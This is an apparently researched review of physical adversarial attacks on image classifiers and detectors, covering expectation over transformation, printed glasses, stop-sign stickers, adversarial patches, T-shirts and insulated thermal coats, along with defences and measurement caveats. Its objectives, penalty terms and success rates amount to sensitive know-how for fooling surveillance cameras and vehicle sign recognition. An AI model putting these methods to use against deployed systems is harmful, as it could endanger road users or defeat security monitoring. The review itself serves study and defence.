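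This requires a gradient through the transformation. For flat pictures, rotating, rescaling, shifting and brightening all have the form t(x) = Ax + b, where b is now a fixed list of numbers and A is a matrix whose entries are the contributions of each original pixel to each new one. For a solid object, x is its texture, the colour pattern on its surface, and t is a renderer, a program that draws the object from a chosen position. Once the pose and light are fixed, a simple renderer also computes Ax + b. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the rendered picture, the gradient with respect to the texture is Aᵀg.

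If a screen pixel mixes 70% of one texture point with 30% of another, and the slope of the loss for that pixel is 5, the slopes for the two texture points are 3.5 and 1.5. A point on the far side of the object contributes to no pixel, so its slope is zero and the attack can improve it only in steps that sample a pose from which it is visible. Athalye and colleagues modified an existing renderer to output A and b for every pose. They averaged over 40 poses per step and reused up to 32 of them in the next step because rendering is slow.

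They also measured the size of the perturbation on the rendered picture instead of the texture, because the picture is what an observer sees. The same change to the texture can be conspicuous where the surface faces the camera and almost invisible where it curves away. They rendered the original and altered objects under the same transformation and took the L2 distance between the two pictures in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equal to people. They subtracted λ times this distance from the objective instead of setting a hard limit, much as Carlini and Wagner had combined distance and label in one formula.

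### From flat pictures to a turtle

Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with full access to its weights and picked every target label at random. They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested each under 1,000 random transformations, with rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and scales from 0.9 to 1.4. They also computed textures for ten simulated objects, including a barrel, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 target labels per object, and tested each of the 200 textures in 100 random poses.

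Athalye and colleagues then had two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, printed in colour on a commercial 3D printer. The target was "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. The researchers took 100 photographs of each object, walking round it and moving it up and down.

| Test | Views | Target label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat pictures | 1,000 each, simulated | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
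| 200 textures on 10 objects | 100 each, simulated | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 100 photographs | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 100 photographs | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Without any attack, the network labelled about 70% of the simulated views correctly, and it recognised the unaltered prints every time. When an attack missed its target label, the network often chose a related one. After "rifle", the turtle's most common label was "revolver", and the baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery". As untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as a success, the turtle worked in 98% of its photographs and the baseball in 90%.

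These are strong results for a method that nobody had tried on solid objects before, but they come from two objects and one network. Athalye and colleagues note that they did not choose the viewpoints randomly, so the percentages depend partly on how the photographer moved. Success rates also varied widely across the simulated textures, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, so some textures worked much less often than average.

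The turtle also only partly meets Lu and colleagues' objection. Its optimisation covered every orientation and let the light halve or double, but varied the camera distance only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. Lu and colleagues had varied distance by a factor of three. They had also attacked a detector, whereas Inception v3 is a classifier, and they repeated their objection on that ground in October 2017 in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Two months later, three of them (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that physical objects could fool detectors, but that even the digital versions needed large perturbations to work across a whole video.

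### Ink, smoothness and reach

EOT handles conditions that vary between views. Other physical limits stay the same in every view, and researchers usually add a separate term for each.

Two of these terms predate EOT and come from *Accessorize to a Crime*, the 2016 paper on printed glasses by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues. Sharif and colleagues found that changing each pixel of a face by 1.7 on average was enough to fool the network digitally. But when they printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error per pixel was 22.9, more than 13 times as large. A physical perturbation therefore has to be much stronger than a digital one and use only colours that the printer can reproduce.

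The non-printability score (NPS) represents the printer's limited range of colours. If P is the set of colours the printer can produce, the score of a pixel with colour p̂ is

NPS(p̂) = Π_{p∈P} |p̂ − p|

The product is zero if the colour is in P, the set of printable colours, and small if it is very close to a colour in P. Adding up the scores of all pixels gives a penalty that pushes the optimiser towards printable colours. To find P, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it, and reduced the more than 10,000 resulting colours to 30 representative ones.

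Later work often uses the distance to the nearest printable colour instead, as in the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022). The two versions can rank colours differently. If a printer could produce only the grey values 0.2 and 0.8, the product would be 0.09 for a pixel of 0.5 and 0.16 for a pixel of 1.0, so the second pixel would score worse. But the distance to the nearest printable value is 0.3 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so the first would score worse. The later version better reflects how far off the printed colour will be, which is what the attacker wants to know.

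Athalye and colleagues dealt with colour differently because their 3D printer's colour errors varied from one print to the next, which would have made any fixed list of colours unreliable. They treated the error as another random transformation, multiplying each colour channel by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. They expect that a more exact model of the printer would have allowed smaller perturbations.

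A realistic set of colours doesn't always weaken an attack, either. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals for vehicle roofs to mislead a drone's camera. They measured their printer's colours with a chart of 216 patches and compared these with an evenly spaced set of colours, keeping all other recorded settings the same. In simulation, the measured colours made the attack stronger on three of six models that label every pixel of a picture, and weaker on two of four detectors. The printed decals had no detectable effect, but the test could only rule out success rates above 13.3%. The rate predicted from simulation was 12.1%, so the test doesn't settle whether the decals work.

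Smoothness is the second term. Sharif and colleagues give two reasons for it: natural surfaces change colour gradually, and cameras rarely record extreme differences between neighbouring pixels accurately. They penalise the total variation of the perturbation r:

TV(r) = Σ_{i,j} √((r_{i,j} − r_{i+1,j})² + (r_{i,j} − r_{i,j+1})²)

Along a single row, neighbouring values in the pattern +8, −8, +8, −8 differ by 16 each time, for a total of 48. The coarser pattern +8, +8, −8, −8 totals only 16, so the penalty favours the kind of pattern that survives blurring. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) traces the penalty to work by Mahendran and Vedaldi and lists seven later studies that adopted it. Thys and colleagues, for instance, combined it with the non-printability score in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019).

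For a distant camera, Shrestha and colleagues combine a penalty of this kind with a filter that removes detail too fine for the camera to record. In their simulation, one image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal two metres wide spans only about 36 pixels. If the decal's pattern is 256 points wide, the camera averages about seven points across each image pixel.

The third term, a mask, represents the part of the scene that the attacker can reach. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, wanted to alter a road sign but not the street behind it. Their mask M is a grid of ones and zeros that multiplies the perturbation, so everything outside the chosen region stays at zero. Their full objective, for a target label l, is

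minimise λ‖M·r‖ + NPS + E_{xᵢ} [L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·r)), l)]

where the xᵢ are different pictures of the sign and Tᵢ moves the perturbation along with it. If the sign is tilted in a picture, Tᵢ tilts the perturbation too.

Eykholt and colleagues also shaped their mask to look like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs. To position it, they first computed a perturbation over the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the changes in the few places where they have the most effect, and then placed the mask there. Sharif and colleagues restricted their perturbation to the frame of the glasses, which covered about 6.5% of the picture.

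| Part of the objective | Condition it stands for |
|---|---|
| Expectation over transformations | distance, angle, light and camera noise that change between views |
| Non-printability score | the colours a printer can produce |
| Total variation | the fine detail that a camera fails to record |
| Mask | the surface the attacker can reach |
| Distance on the viewed image | what an observer would notice |

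### One problem, two sets of conditions

Digital and physical attacks can share one formula:

minimise E_{t∼T} [L(f(t(x + r)), l)] over all r in S

Digital and physical attacks both need a loss that measures how far the model is from the wrong answer, a gradient that shows how to lower that loss, and a set S of permitted changes. In the simplest digital attack, T contains only the transformation that leaves the picture unchanged, so the expectation disappears, and S contains every perturbation within the budget ε that keeps the pixel values valid. For a printed sticker, T covers many views, and S contains patterns that a printer can produce, a camera can record and the attacker can put in place. Researchers often turn parts of S into penalties, such as the terms for ink and smoothness.

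A physical attacker cannot alter the background or use most fine detail, but can often change the remaining surface by more than any usual digital budget allows. An ε from a digital experiment is therefore a poor measure of how difficult the same attack would be with a sticker.

Digital attacks can use the expectation too. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) produces pictures of, for example, 256 by 256 pixels, while the classifier may expect 224 by 224, so it uses EOT to average over random ways of resizing and cropping them. Aichberger and colleagues apply the same principle when they optimise their screen patches over 12 requests and 12 screenshots. Athalye and colleagues add that EOT defeats defences that transform the input at random, since an attacker can average over those transformations too. An attacker needs the expectation whenever something unpredictable happens between the perturbation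 and the model, and a camera is the most common reason.

### Conditions that nobody sampled

EOT covers only the conditions in T, and Athalye and colleagues say that it gives no guarantees outside the chosen distribution. In the two-view example, suppose there is a third view, C, with a margin of 1 − 2a − 2b. The solution that works for both A and B, a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, leaves this margin at 1, its value with no perturbation. The solution for A alone would have lowered it to −1. Optimising over more views can therefore weaken an attack in a view that the attacker left out.

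An attack may still work beyond its sampled range, as the printed turtle did in real rooms that the simulation only roughly imitated. But Eykholt and colleagues doubted that simulated transformations capture everything that affects a real object, so they included real photographs of signs from different distances and angles and in different light, along with artificial changes in brightness and position. Athalye and colleagues reply that this requires taking and preparing many photographs for every object, and that it doesn't extend in any obvious way to solid objects, where the relation between texture and picture is more complicated. Photographs are also samples, and although they can include effects the attacker didn't think of, they include only those present when they were taken.

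Recent papers often sample narrow ranges of transformations. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which attacks traffic signs, samples rotations of up to 15 degrees and sizes between 0.9 and 1.1 times the original. If the original size corresponds to a distance of 20 metres, those sizes cover distances from about 22 to 18 metres, which a car at 36 kilometres per hour crosses in 0.4 seconds. *Vision Transformers* (2025) samples a much wider range of sizes, from 25% to 125%, and rotations of up to 20 degrees. The usual set of transformations also lacked blur and changes of resolution, which a moving car's camera produces, so *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) added both.

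Widening the distribution of transformations makes the problem harder, so sampling everything is not a solution. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider distribution generally requires a larger perturbation, and that for some distributions no perturbation works, such as when the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) limits its transformations to effects with a justified range, such as tilts of up to 35 degrees, because overly complex ones make it difficult to find a suitable example at all.

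The attacker must also choose how often to sample each condition. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the search may fail to converge when the sign is small in the picture, but the attack needs some small signs to work from far away. The researchers got their best results by sampling small signs 20% of the time and larger ones 80% of the time. When a car approaches at a steady speed, the sign looks small for most of the approach and grows quickly only at the end, so these proportions don't match real driving.

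## Glasses, road signs, patches and clothing that mislead vision models

Researchers made adversarial objects before they had a general method for averaging over viewing conditions. The printed glasses of 2016 only had to work for one wearer in one room. Later objects had to work when filmed from a moving car, when printed on cloth that folds, or when filmed with a thermal camera.

### Glasses frames that change who a network recognises

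Sharif and colleagues studied two kinds of attack on face recognition networks. "Dodging" is an untargeted attack, in which the wearer wants to be identified as any other person, and "impersonation" is a targeted attack, in which the wearer wants to be identified as one particular person.

Sharif and colleagues had full access to three face-recognition networks. Other researchers had built the first, which recognised 2,622 celebrities. It had not been trained on anyone from the laboratory, so Sharif's team reused most of its layers in two new networks, which recognised 10 and 143 people, including themselves. Both new networks labelled about 97% of new photographs correctly. When the team changed the colours of the glasses frames digitally, dodging worked every time on all three networks. Impersonation worked every time on the two new networks and in 91.7% of attempts on the celebrity network.

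For the physical test, three of the researchers wore printed frames. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs.

| Wearer | People the network knows | Images in which the wearer avoided recognition | Impersonation target | Images labelled as the target | Same, with a confidence threshold |
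|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| B | 10 | 97.2% | wearer C | 88% | 75% |
| C, larger frames | 10 | 80% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows the results if an operator accepts a name only when the network gives it a probability of at least 0.85 (for 10 people) or 0.90 (for 143). Under this rule, three of the six impersonations worked in at least 75% of images, and two never worked. Even without the threshold, wearer C's result as Clive Owen is close to chance, which would be about 11% if the frames had spread his images evenly over the nine other people.

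Wearer C was also the only person who wore glasses in the ten-person network's training photographs. Frames of the usual size, which covered about 6% of the picture, never stopped that network from recognising him, and he needed frames that covered 10%. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

The dodging figures lack a control for the effect of wearing any thick, brightly coloured frames. The comparison photographs show the wearers without frames, so they don't isolate the effect of the optimised colours. This matters because randomly coloured frames were enough to avoid recognition in several digital tests on Face++, a commercial face recognition service. The control matters less for impersonation, since covering part of a face is unlikely to make a network identify the wearer as the same chosen stranger in every photograph.

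Face++ returned only the three most likely names with confidence scores, so Sharif and colleagues had no gradient to follow. They started with 25 random colour patterns and repeatedly moved them towards those that had scored best. All four impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, with an average of 25 to 134 queries. They didn't print these frames, so the attack was digital only. For attackers who use a surrogate model instead, *FACESEC* (2021), an evaluation of five face recognition systems that also covers accessories, reports that knowing the target's architecture helps significantly more than knowing its training data.

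Sharif and colleagues designed their 2016 glasses to be inconspicuous but did not ask anyone whether they were. In a follow-up, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues used a neural network to produce the patterns and asked people whether the glasses were inconspicuous. They also made glasses that several people could use, whereas each 2016 pair was computed from photographs of its wearer.

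### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues tested attacks on road signs outdoors, using two small classifiers that they had built themselves and had full access to. LISA-CNN had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, distinguished 17 kinds of American road sign and labelled 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German ones, and reached 95.7%.

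In the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side. An image counted as a success only if the classifier gave the chosen wrong label and had labelled an unaltered sign correctly from the same position. For the drive-by tests, they fixed a smartphone to a car, started filming about 76 metres from the sign, drove past at up to 32 kilometres per hour and used every tenth frame.

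| Altered object | Classifier | Chosen label | Photographs | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, subtle poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, stickers shaped like graffiti | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | not reported |
| Right-turn sign, poster with a faded arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | not reported |
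| Stop sign, black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The black and white stickers succeeded 100% of the time, but sometimes by a narrow margin. From 1.5 metres away and 45 degrees to the side, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. The graffiti failed in five positions, all within 3 metres of the sign, and in four of them LISA-CNN still classified the sign as "Stop". The percentage for the right-turn sign understates the attack's effect, because the classifier never gave the correct label, and the four cases counted as failures were wrong labels other than "Stop".

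The sticker attack also worked on household objects and on a larger network, Inception v3. With stickers attached, the network labelled a microwave as a phone in 9 of 10 photographs and a coffee mug as a cash machine in 10 of 14.

The road sign tests depended on manual cropping, which a car doesn't get. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each sign out of the picture by hand before classifying it, so that it matched the images used to optimise the attack. When they cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the black and white stickers produced the chosen label in 70% of images for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. They produced any wrong label in 90% and 100% of images, respectively, so random cropping mainly reduced the attacker's control over which error occurred.

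### The dispute over detectors

In October 2017, Lu and colleagues objected mainly to the cropping. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published stop signs, and both still found the signs. They argued that cutting out a sign and resizing it to a fixed size removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which the attack was supposed to survive. A detector has to find its own box, and the box's position varies each time. They concluded that there was no evidence yet of a physical pattern that could fool a detector.

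Eykholt's group answered with *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), which keeps most of the earlier method but changes the loss. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, YOLO v2 divides a picture into 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, which makes 1,805 boxes. Every box has 85 numbers: four for its position and size, one for the probability that it contains any object, and 80 for the possible classes. To make a stop sign disappear, the attack has to lower the "stop sign" probability in all of these boxes, so the optimiser works on the highest one:

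minimise E [max_b P_b(stop sign)]

where b runs over the boxes and E is the average over viewing conditions.

In a laboratory video, YOLO v2 failed to recognise the altered signs in over 85% of frames. Outdoors, it failed in 72.5% of frames when a poster covered the sign and in 63.5% when the sign carried stickers. The same signs also misled Faster R-CNN, which the group had not used to generate them. Robohub's *physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, the group's own account, reports that the attack worked less well on Faster R-CNN.

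ShapeShifter, published by Shang-Tse Chen and colleagues in 2018, directly attacks Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. ShapeShifter runs the first stage, keeps the proposed regions fixed and attacks the classification in all of them together, averaging over viewing conditions. The attack was targeted, so Faster R-CNN still detected the resulting signs but classified them as objects chosen by the attackers, such as a person or a sports ball.

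These results disprove the claim that no such pattern exists, and by the end of 2017 Lu and colleagues had themselves reported physical objects that fooled detectors. Their doubt about the practical danger is harder to dismiss, because YOLO v2 still found the sign with stickers in more than a third of the outdoor frames. Whether a car would stop depends on how many detections its software needs and how early they occur as the car approaches. The attackers also knew YOLO's weights, and the more effective version of the attack covered the entire sign.

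### The adversarial patch

The stop signs and glasses were each made for one object or one face. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Tom Brown and colleagues at Google removed this restriction with a round, colourful sticker that makes a classifier label an image "toaster" when the sticker appears beside other objects. In their demonstration, a network correctly labelled a banana on a table until someone put the sticker next to it.

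The patch replaces part of the picture, whereas earlier perturbations were added to it. If M is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and p is the pattern, the model receives

x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·p

The attack sets no limit ε on how much the pixels can change, so the pixels of the patch p can take any valid value. The attacker optimises the patch using expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages over many photographs x and over positions, sizes and rotations of the patch. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know what else will be in the picture.

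Brown and colleagues deliberately used a patch that is easy to see, although a passer-by may take it for a sticker or a piece of art. As Gilmer and colleagues argued a year later, few real attackers need an undetectable change.

A visible, confined pattern suits the physical world partly because it can have a stronger effect than a faint perturbation across the whole picture. In the linear example used earlier for FGSM, changing each of 150,528 inputs by two grey levels shifted the score by 1.18. A patch over 5% of the picture covers about 7,526 inputs. If it changes them by half the brightness range on average, it shifts the same score by 7,526 × 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 3.8, more than three times as much. The patch can also lose much of its contrast in printing and still have an effect, while an error of a few grey levels would swamp the faint perturbation.

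Replacing pixels also makes the result less dependent on what lies underneath, because an opaque sticker looks the same on any background, while a faint perturbation has the right effect only when it lines up with the picture it was computed for. The attacker has to control only one small surface, which they can make in advance and carry to the scene. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists patches, glasses frames and textures for solid objects as physically realizable attacks. By the definition above, the 2016 glasses were already a patch, though one fitted to a single face.

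Brown and colleagues thought their patch worked because a classifier has to give one label to a picture that may show several things. The classifier learns to name the most conspicuous one, and the patch is more conspicuous than any real object. A detector labels every object separately, so it might report a toaster next to the banana. To hide an object from a detector, a patch has to suppress the boxes the detector would draw around that object.

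### Patterns that hide people

Sharif and colleagues had made a first attempt at this in 2016, though only digitally. They altered 20 portraits to hide the faces from the Viola-Jones detector, then the most popular face-detection software, and succeeded with 19. The changes averaged 16 grey levels per pixel, summed over the three colours, and were often easy to see. After they added items such as a wig or a winter hat to the pictures, all 20 attacks worked and the average change fell to 3 levels.

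In 2019, Thys and colleagues designed a pattern to hide people from the object detector YOLO v2, to which they had full access. People vary more in appearance than stop signs do, and one pattern has to work across different builds, clothing and postures. YOLO v2 multiplies the probability that a box contains any object by the probability that the object is a person, so an attacker can try to lower either probability or their product. Lowering the object probability alone worked best. The detector missed people who held the printed pattern in front of their bodies.

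The board had to face the camera and stay flat. In *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues printed a pattern on clothing, which added the problem of folds. When a flat board tilts, the positions of its four corners determine where every other point appears. On a shirt, each part of the cloth moves differently. To record these movements, they printed a checkerboard on a shirt, filmed someone walking in it and located the corners of the squares in each frame. They then described the movement of the cloth with a thin plate spline, a function that carries each marked point to its new position while bending as little as possible in between:

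f(u, v) = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + Σᵢ wᵢ U(dᵢ), with U(d) = d² log d

Here (u, v) is a point on the flat pattern and dᵢ is its distance from the i-th marked point. The first three terms shift, stretch and slant the whole pattern, and the sum adds the local bends. One such function gives the point's new horizontal position and another gives its new vertical position. Xu and colleagues averaged over these deformations along with other transformations.

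Against YOLO v2, the shirt attack succeeded in 74% of cases digitally and 57% physically. The best earlier method reached only 18% in the physical comparison. The gap of 17 percentage points includes the effects of everything the simulation left out, so it doesn't measure the effect of the cloth alone. The shirt works only from the front, as Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*.

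### Coats for thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the temperature of a surface, so a printed pattern doesn't affect the image. Members of Zhu's group earlier used a board of small light bulbs and then clothing covered in insulating material. The clothing looked strange, and seven people needed 15 days to make it. Their 2026 coat has squares of insulation on the inside. The squares appear as dark patches to a thermal camera, but the coat looks ordinary in visible light.

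Here the optimiser can choose only where each square goes and how far to rotate it, not its colour. Zhu and colleagues built computer models of a person and a coat from real thermal photographs, rendered them from all sides and placed them in thermal pictures of streets. They then searched for the arrangement of squares that gave the lowest object score in the box around the person. During the search, they slightly varied the squares' positions and temperatures, because cloth moves and the weather changes. They attacked YOLOv9, which they had adapted to thermal images and had full access to.

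Eight volunteers then turned on the spot in front of a thermal camera at distances of 3, 5 and 7 metres. The test produced 6,000 frames, 2,000 for each of three kinds of clothing. The figures show how often the detector missed the wearer.

| Clothing | Simulation | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 4.7% | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Coat with squares in random places | 38.2% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
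| Coat with optimised squares | 86.4% | 80.1% | 76.9% |

The row for random squares provides a control that the dodging test with glasses lacked. It shows that insulation alone hides some wearers, but the squares' arrangement accounts for most of the effect. In simulation, covering more of the coat made the attack slightly weaker, so the coat doesn't work just by hiding body heat.

The loss between simulation and reality is 6 to 10 percentage points, smaller than for the T-shirt. A camera may capture large dark squares better than a detailed print, and the model covered every viewing angle. But the detectors, cameras and tests all differed, so comparing the two gaps can't establish which modelling method is better. Studies can also define success differently. Guo and colleagues list several measures for attacks on detectors, including the drop in average precision, the rise in false detections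 and the share of objects that vanish. Zhu and colleagues count every missed person, including those the detector would have missed in an ordinary coat, whereas Eykholt and colleagues excluded such cases.

At 5 metres, the coat had success rates above 77% from every side. The rate dropped quickly beyond 8 metres because the pattern became too small in the picture. When standing wearers crossed their arms, the rate fell from 81.1% to 60.8%. In weather above about 30 degrees Celsius, the squares are nearly as warm as the body and the pattern fades.

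The coat's success also depended on the attacker knowing the detector. It hid its wearers from YOLOv8 in 50.1% of cases and from DINO, which has a different design, in 18.6%. A second coat, optimised against three other detectors together, raised these rates to 68.3% and 57.3%.

Zhu and colleagues tested nine defences in simulation. Adversarial training worked best, lowering the attack's success rate from 86.4% to 75.1%. They trained the model on one altered picture for every nine ordinary ones. A larger share of altered pictures might have helped more, but it lowered precision on ordinary pictures by over 10 percentage points.

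### Lasting through a video and across sensors

Surveillance systems usually use a tracker to link detections from frame to frame. The tracker gives each person an identity, which it typically keeps for a while if the detector loses them. To disappear from the record, a person has to go undetected for many frames in a row, and an attack's high success rate per frame doesn't guarantee that.

Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, argue that measuring an attack's success frame by frame is no longer enough to judge the risk. They want tests to also report how long an error lasts and whether the system keeps each identity attached to the right person. An attack on tracking may cause the system to swap two people's identities, or to create a false track that continues after the real person has left, rather than hide anyone. This might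 do lasting damage even if the detector finds everyone in most frames.

The insulated coat does not hide its wearer from an ordinary camera, so a system that raises the alarm when either an ordinary or an infrared camera finds a person would still catch them. Zhu and colleagues mention attempts to mislead both kinds of camera at once, using a version of the bulb board, patches with one shape for both sensors, or clothes made with films that give off little heat radiation. Each design has to work in two images formed by different physical processes, and a change that helps in one may be useless in the other.

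Dela Cruz and colleagues also describe clothing whose pattern the wearer activates by heating it. Until then it can look harmless to both cameras, so watching the wearer beforehand wouldn't reveal the attack. As a defense, they suggest treating disagreement between the sensors as a warning. A person who shows up clearly in visible light but not in the thermal image is unusual, and the insulated coat produces this combination.

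They consider most surveillance research still too narrow to support strong claims about real use, since results vary with the camera and the distance. For example, the main test of the thermal coat used one camera model at three distances, all within the range where the coat works well, and scored each frame separately.

### Changing the light or the lens

Some physical attacks don't alter the object. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes a small device that shines infrared light onto the attacker's face. People nearby can't see the light, but many cameras record it. The reported success rate of over 70% measures how often a search over a large dataset found a misleading pattern that infrared light could produce, not how often live attempts fooled a camera. Sharif and colleagues mention an older pair of glasses that used near-infrared lights to obscure the face with noise so that software couldn't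 detect it. This method needs no optimisation, but it can't make the wearer pass as someone else.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that uses a mostly transparent sticker on the camera lens. In the notation x′ = c(s′, v), the attacker changes c and leaves the scene s′ as it is. The sticker is too close to be in focus, so it can add only soft, translucent spots to the image, and the optimiser adjusts their positions and colours. The spots stay in the same place in the image wherever the camera points, so one sticker can mislead a classifier about every object of a chosen type, from any angle. However, the attacker needs physical access to the camera.

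## Whether laboratory results hold for deployed systems

Researchers mostly tested adversarial glasses, stop-sign stickers and coats on one model whose weights they knew. In a car or a surveillance network, the model is only one component. Other software may combine its results over many frames, store them or compare them with data from a second sensor, so fooling the model doesn't necessarily change what the product does. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues include among the gaps between research and practice that academics often study models in isolation, although in use they form part of larger pipelines.

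### Three levels of measurement

Researchers measure an attack's success at three levels:

- The model on stored images: they insert a simulated patch into photographs and run the model on the result.
- The model on camera footage: they print the patch, film it and run the model on the frames.
- The whole product: they put the patch in front of a car or camera that is on sale and record what it does.

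The word "physical" doesn't reliably indicate how an attack was tested. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) drew stickers and glasses onto stored images and ignored printing and changes of viewpoint. They did so because they were testing defences, and an attacker with a real sticker would face further difficulties. They call these attacks "physically realizable", a term they use interchangeably with "physical attacks".

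An attack's success rate per frame can differ greatly from its effect on the whole system. Suppose a car records 100 frames as it approaches a stop sign, and an attack hides the sign from the detector only in the last 50, a success rate of 50% per frame. If the car stores any sign it detects until it drives past, it still has the stop sign stored at the junction, so the attack fails completely. An attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent stop sign in only the last 50 frames has the same success rate per frame, but it succeeds completely because the car stores the fake sign. If a single detection is enough for the car to store a sign, a fake that works in just one frame out of 100 has the same effect.

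*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example and reports finding this kind of memory in commercially available cars.

### Simulated patches in realistic light

Results on stored images can mislead researchers even about the model itself. Many researchers paste a square patch onto a picture as if it faced the camera in full light. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) measured how much this exaggerates an attack. They collected 14,651 road signs from street photographs and worked out how a patch would look on each.

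Four points on a sign's outline usually determine how to tilt and stretch the patch. For the light, they replace the patch P with

P′ = αP + β

where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. They estimate both from the range of pixel values on the real sign. If a sign in the shade has α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, black (0) becomes 0.1 and white (1) becomes 0.6, so the patch keeps only half its contrast. To choose among ways of doing this, they compared the results with 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without a printed patch.

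The table compares a simple simulation with the realistic one. It shows the share of signs that a detector found without the patch but missed or mislabelled with it. The small patch is 10 by 10 inches, and the large version is two patches of 10 by 20 inches. The attacker knows the detector's weights.

| Detector | Small, simple | Small, realistic | Large, simple | Large, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
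| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, trained on patches | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, trained on patches | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| DINO, trained on patches | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

Realistic rendering cut the success of small patches on ordinary detectors by about half. The simple simulation also did not predict which types of sign were easiest to attack. Lighting mattered more than perspective. Without the lighting correction, success rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Rendering may not explain the whole gap, though, because the two tests used different patches. The researchers computed the patches from one clean drawing of each sign for the simple simulation, and from 50 photographs for the realistic one.

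Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are a smaller threat than researchers had believed and that adversarial training is an effective defence. Both conclusions fit the small patch much better than the large one, which still defeated the adversarially trained versions of Faster R-CNN and YOLOF on more than half of the signs. Hingun's group replies that such large patches are conspicuous, but Eykholt's group used patches of about this size on stop signs, and as Gilmer and colleagues argued, few attackers need to go unnoticed. The benchmark is also digital, so it leaves out any effects of printing and photographing the patches.

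### Training on pixel budgets and facing stickers

Wu and colleagues tested whether networks trained to resist small changes to every pixel also resist attacks that use glasses and stickers. They tested the glasses on a network that recognised ten celebrities.

The most robust network, trained on PGD examples with a budget of 8 grey levels, labelled fewer than 40% of the faces correctly once the glasses attack ran for enough steps. Its accuracy without any attack was below 70%, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary network. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common label. It did worse on the faces, with accuracy below 20% even against fairly weak attacks. On 40 stop signs with simulated stickers, the best adversarially trained network stayed below 50% against strong attacks, and smoothing reached slightly more than 60%.

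Wu and colleagues adversarially trained one face network with a perturbation limit that rose in stages to 16 grey levels. It kept 73.6% accuracy when PGD could change every pixel by up to 8 levels, while the ordinary network fell to 0%. But networks trained this way were among the weaker ones against adversarial glasses. The frames change few pixels, but they can change them by far more than 16 levels, and the training included nothing similar. High robust accuracy on a standard benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can resist a sticker attack.

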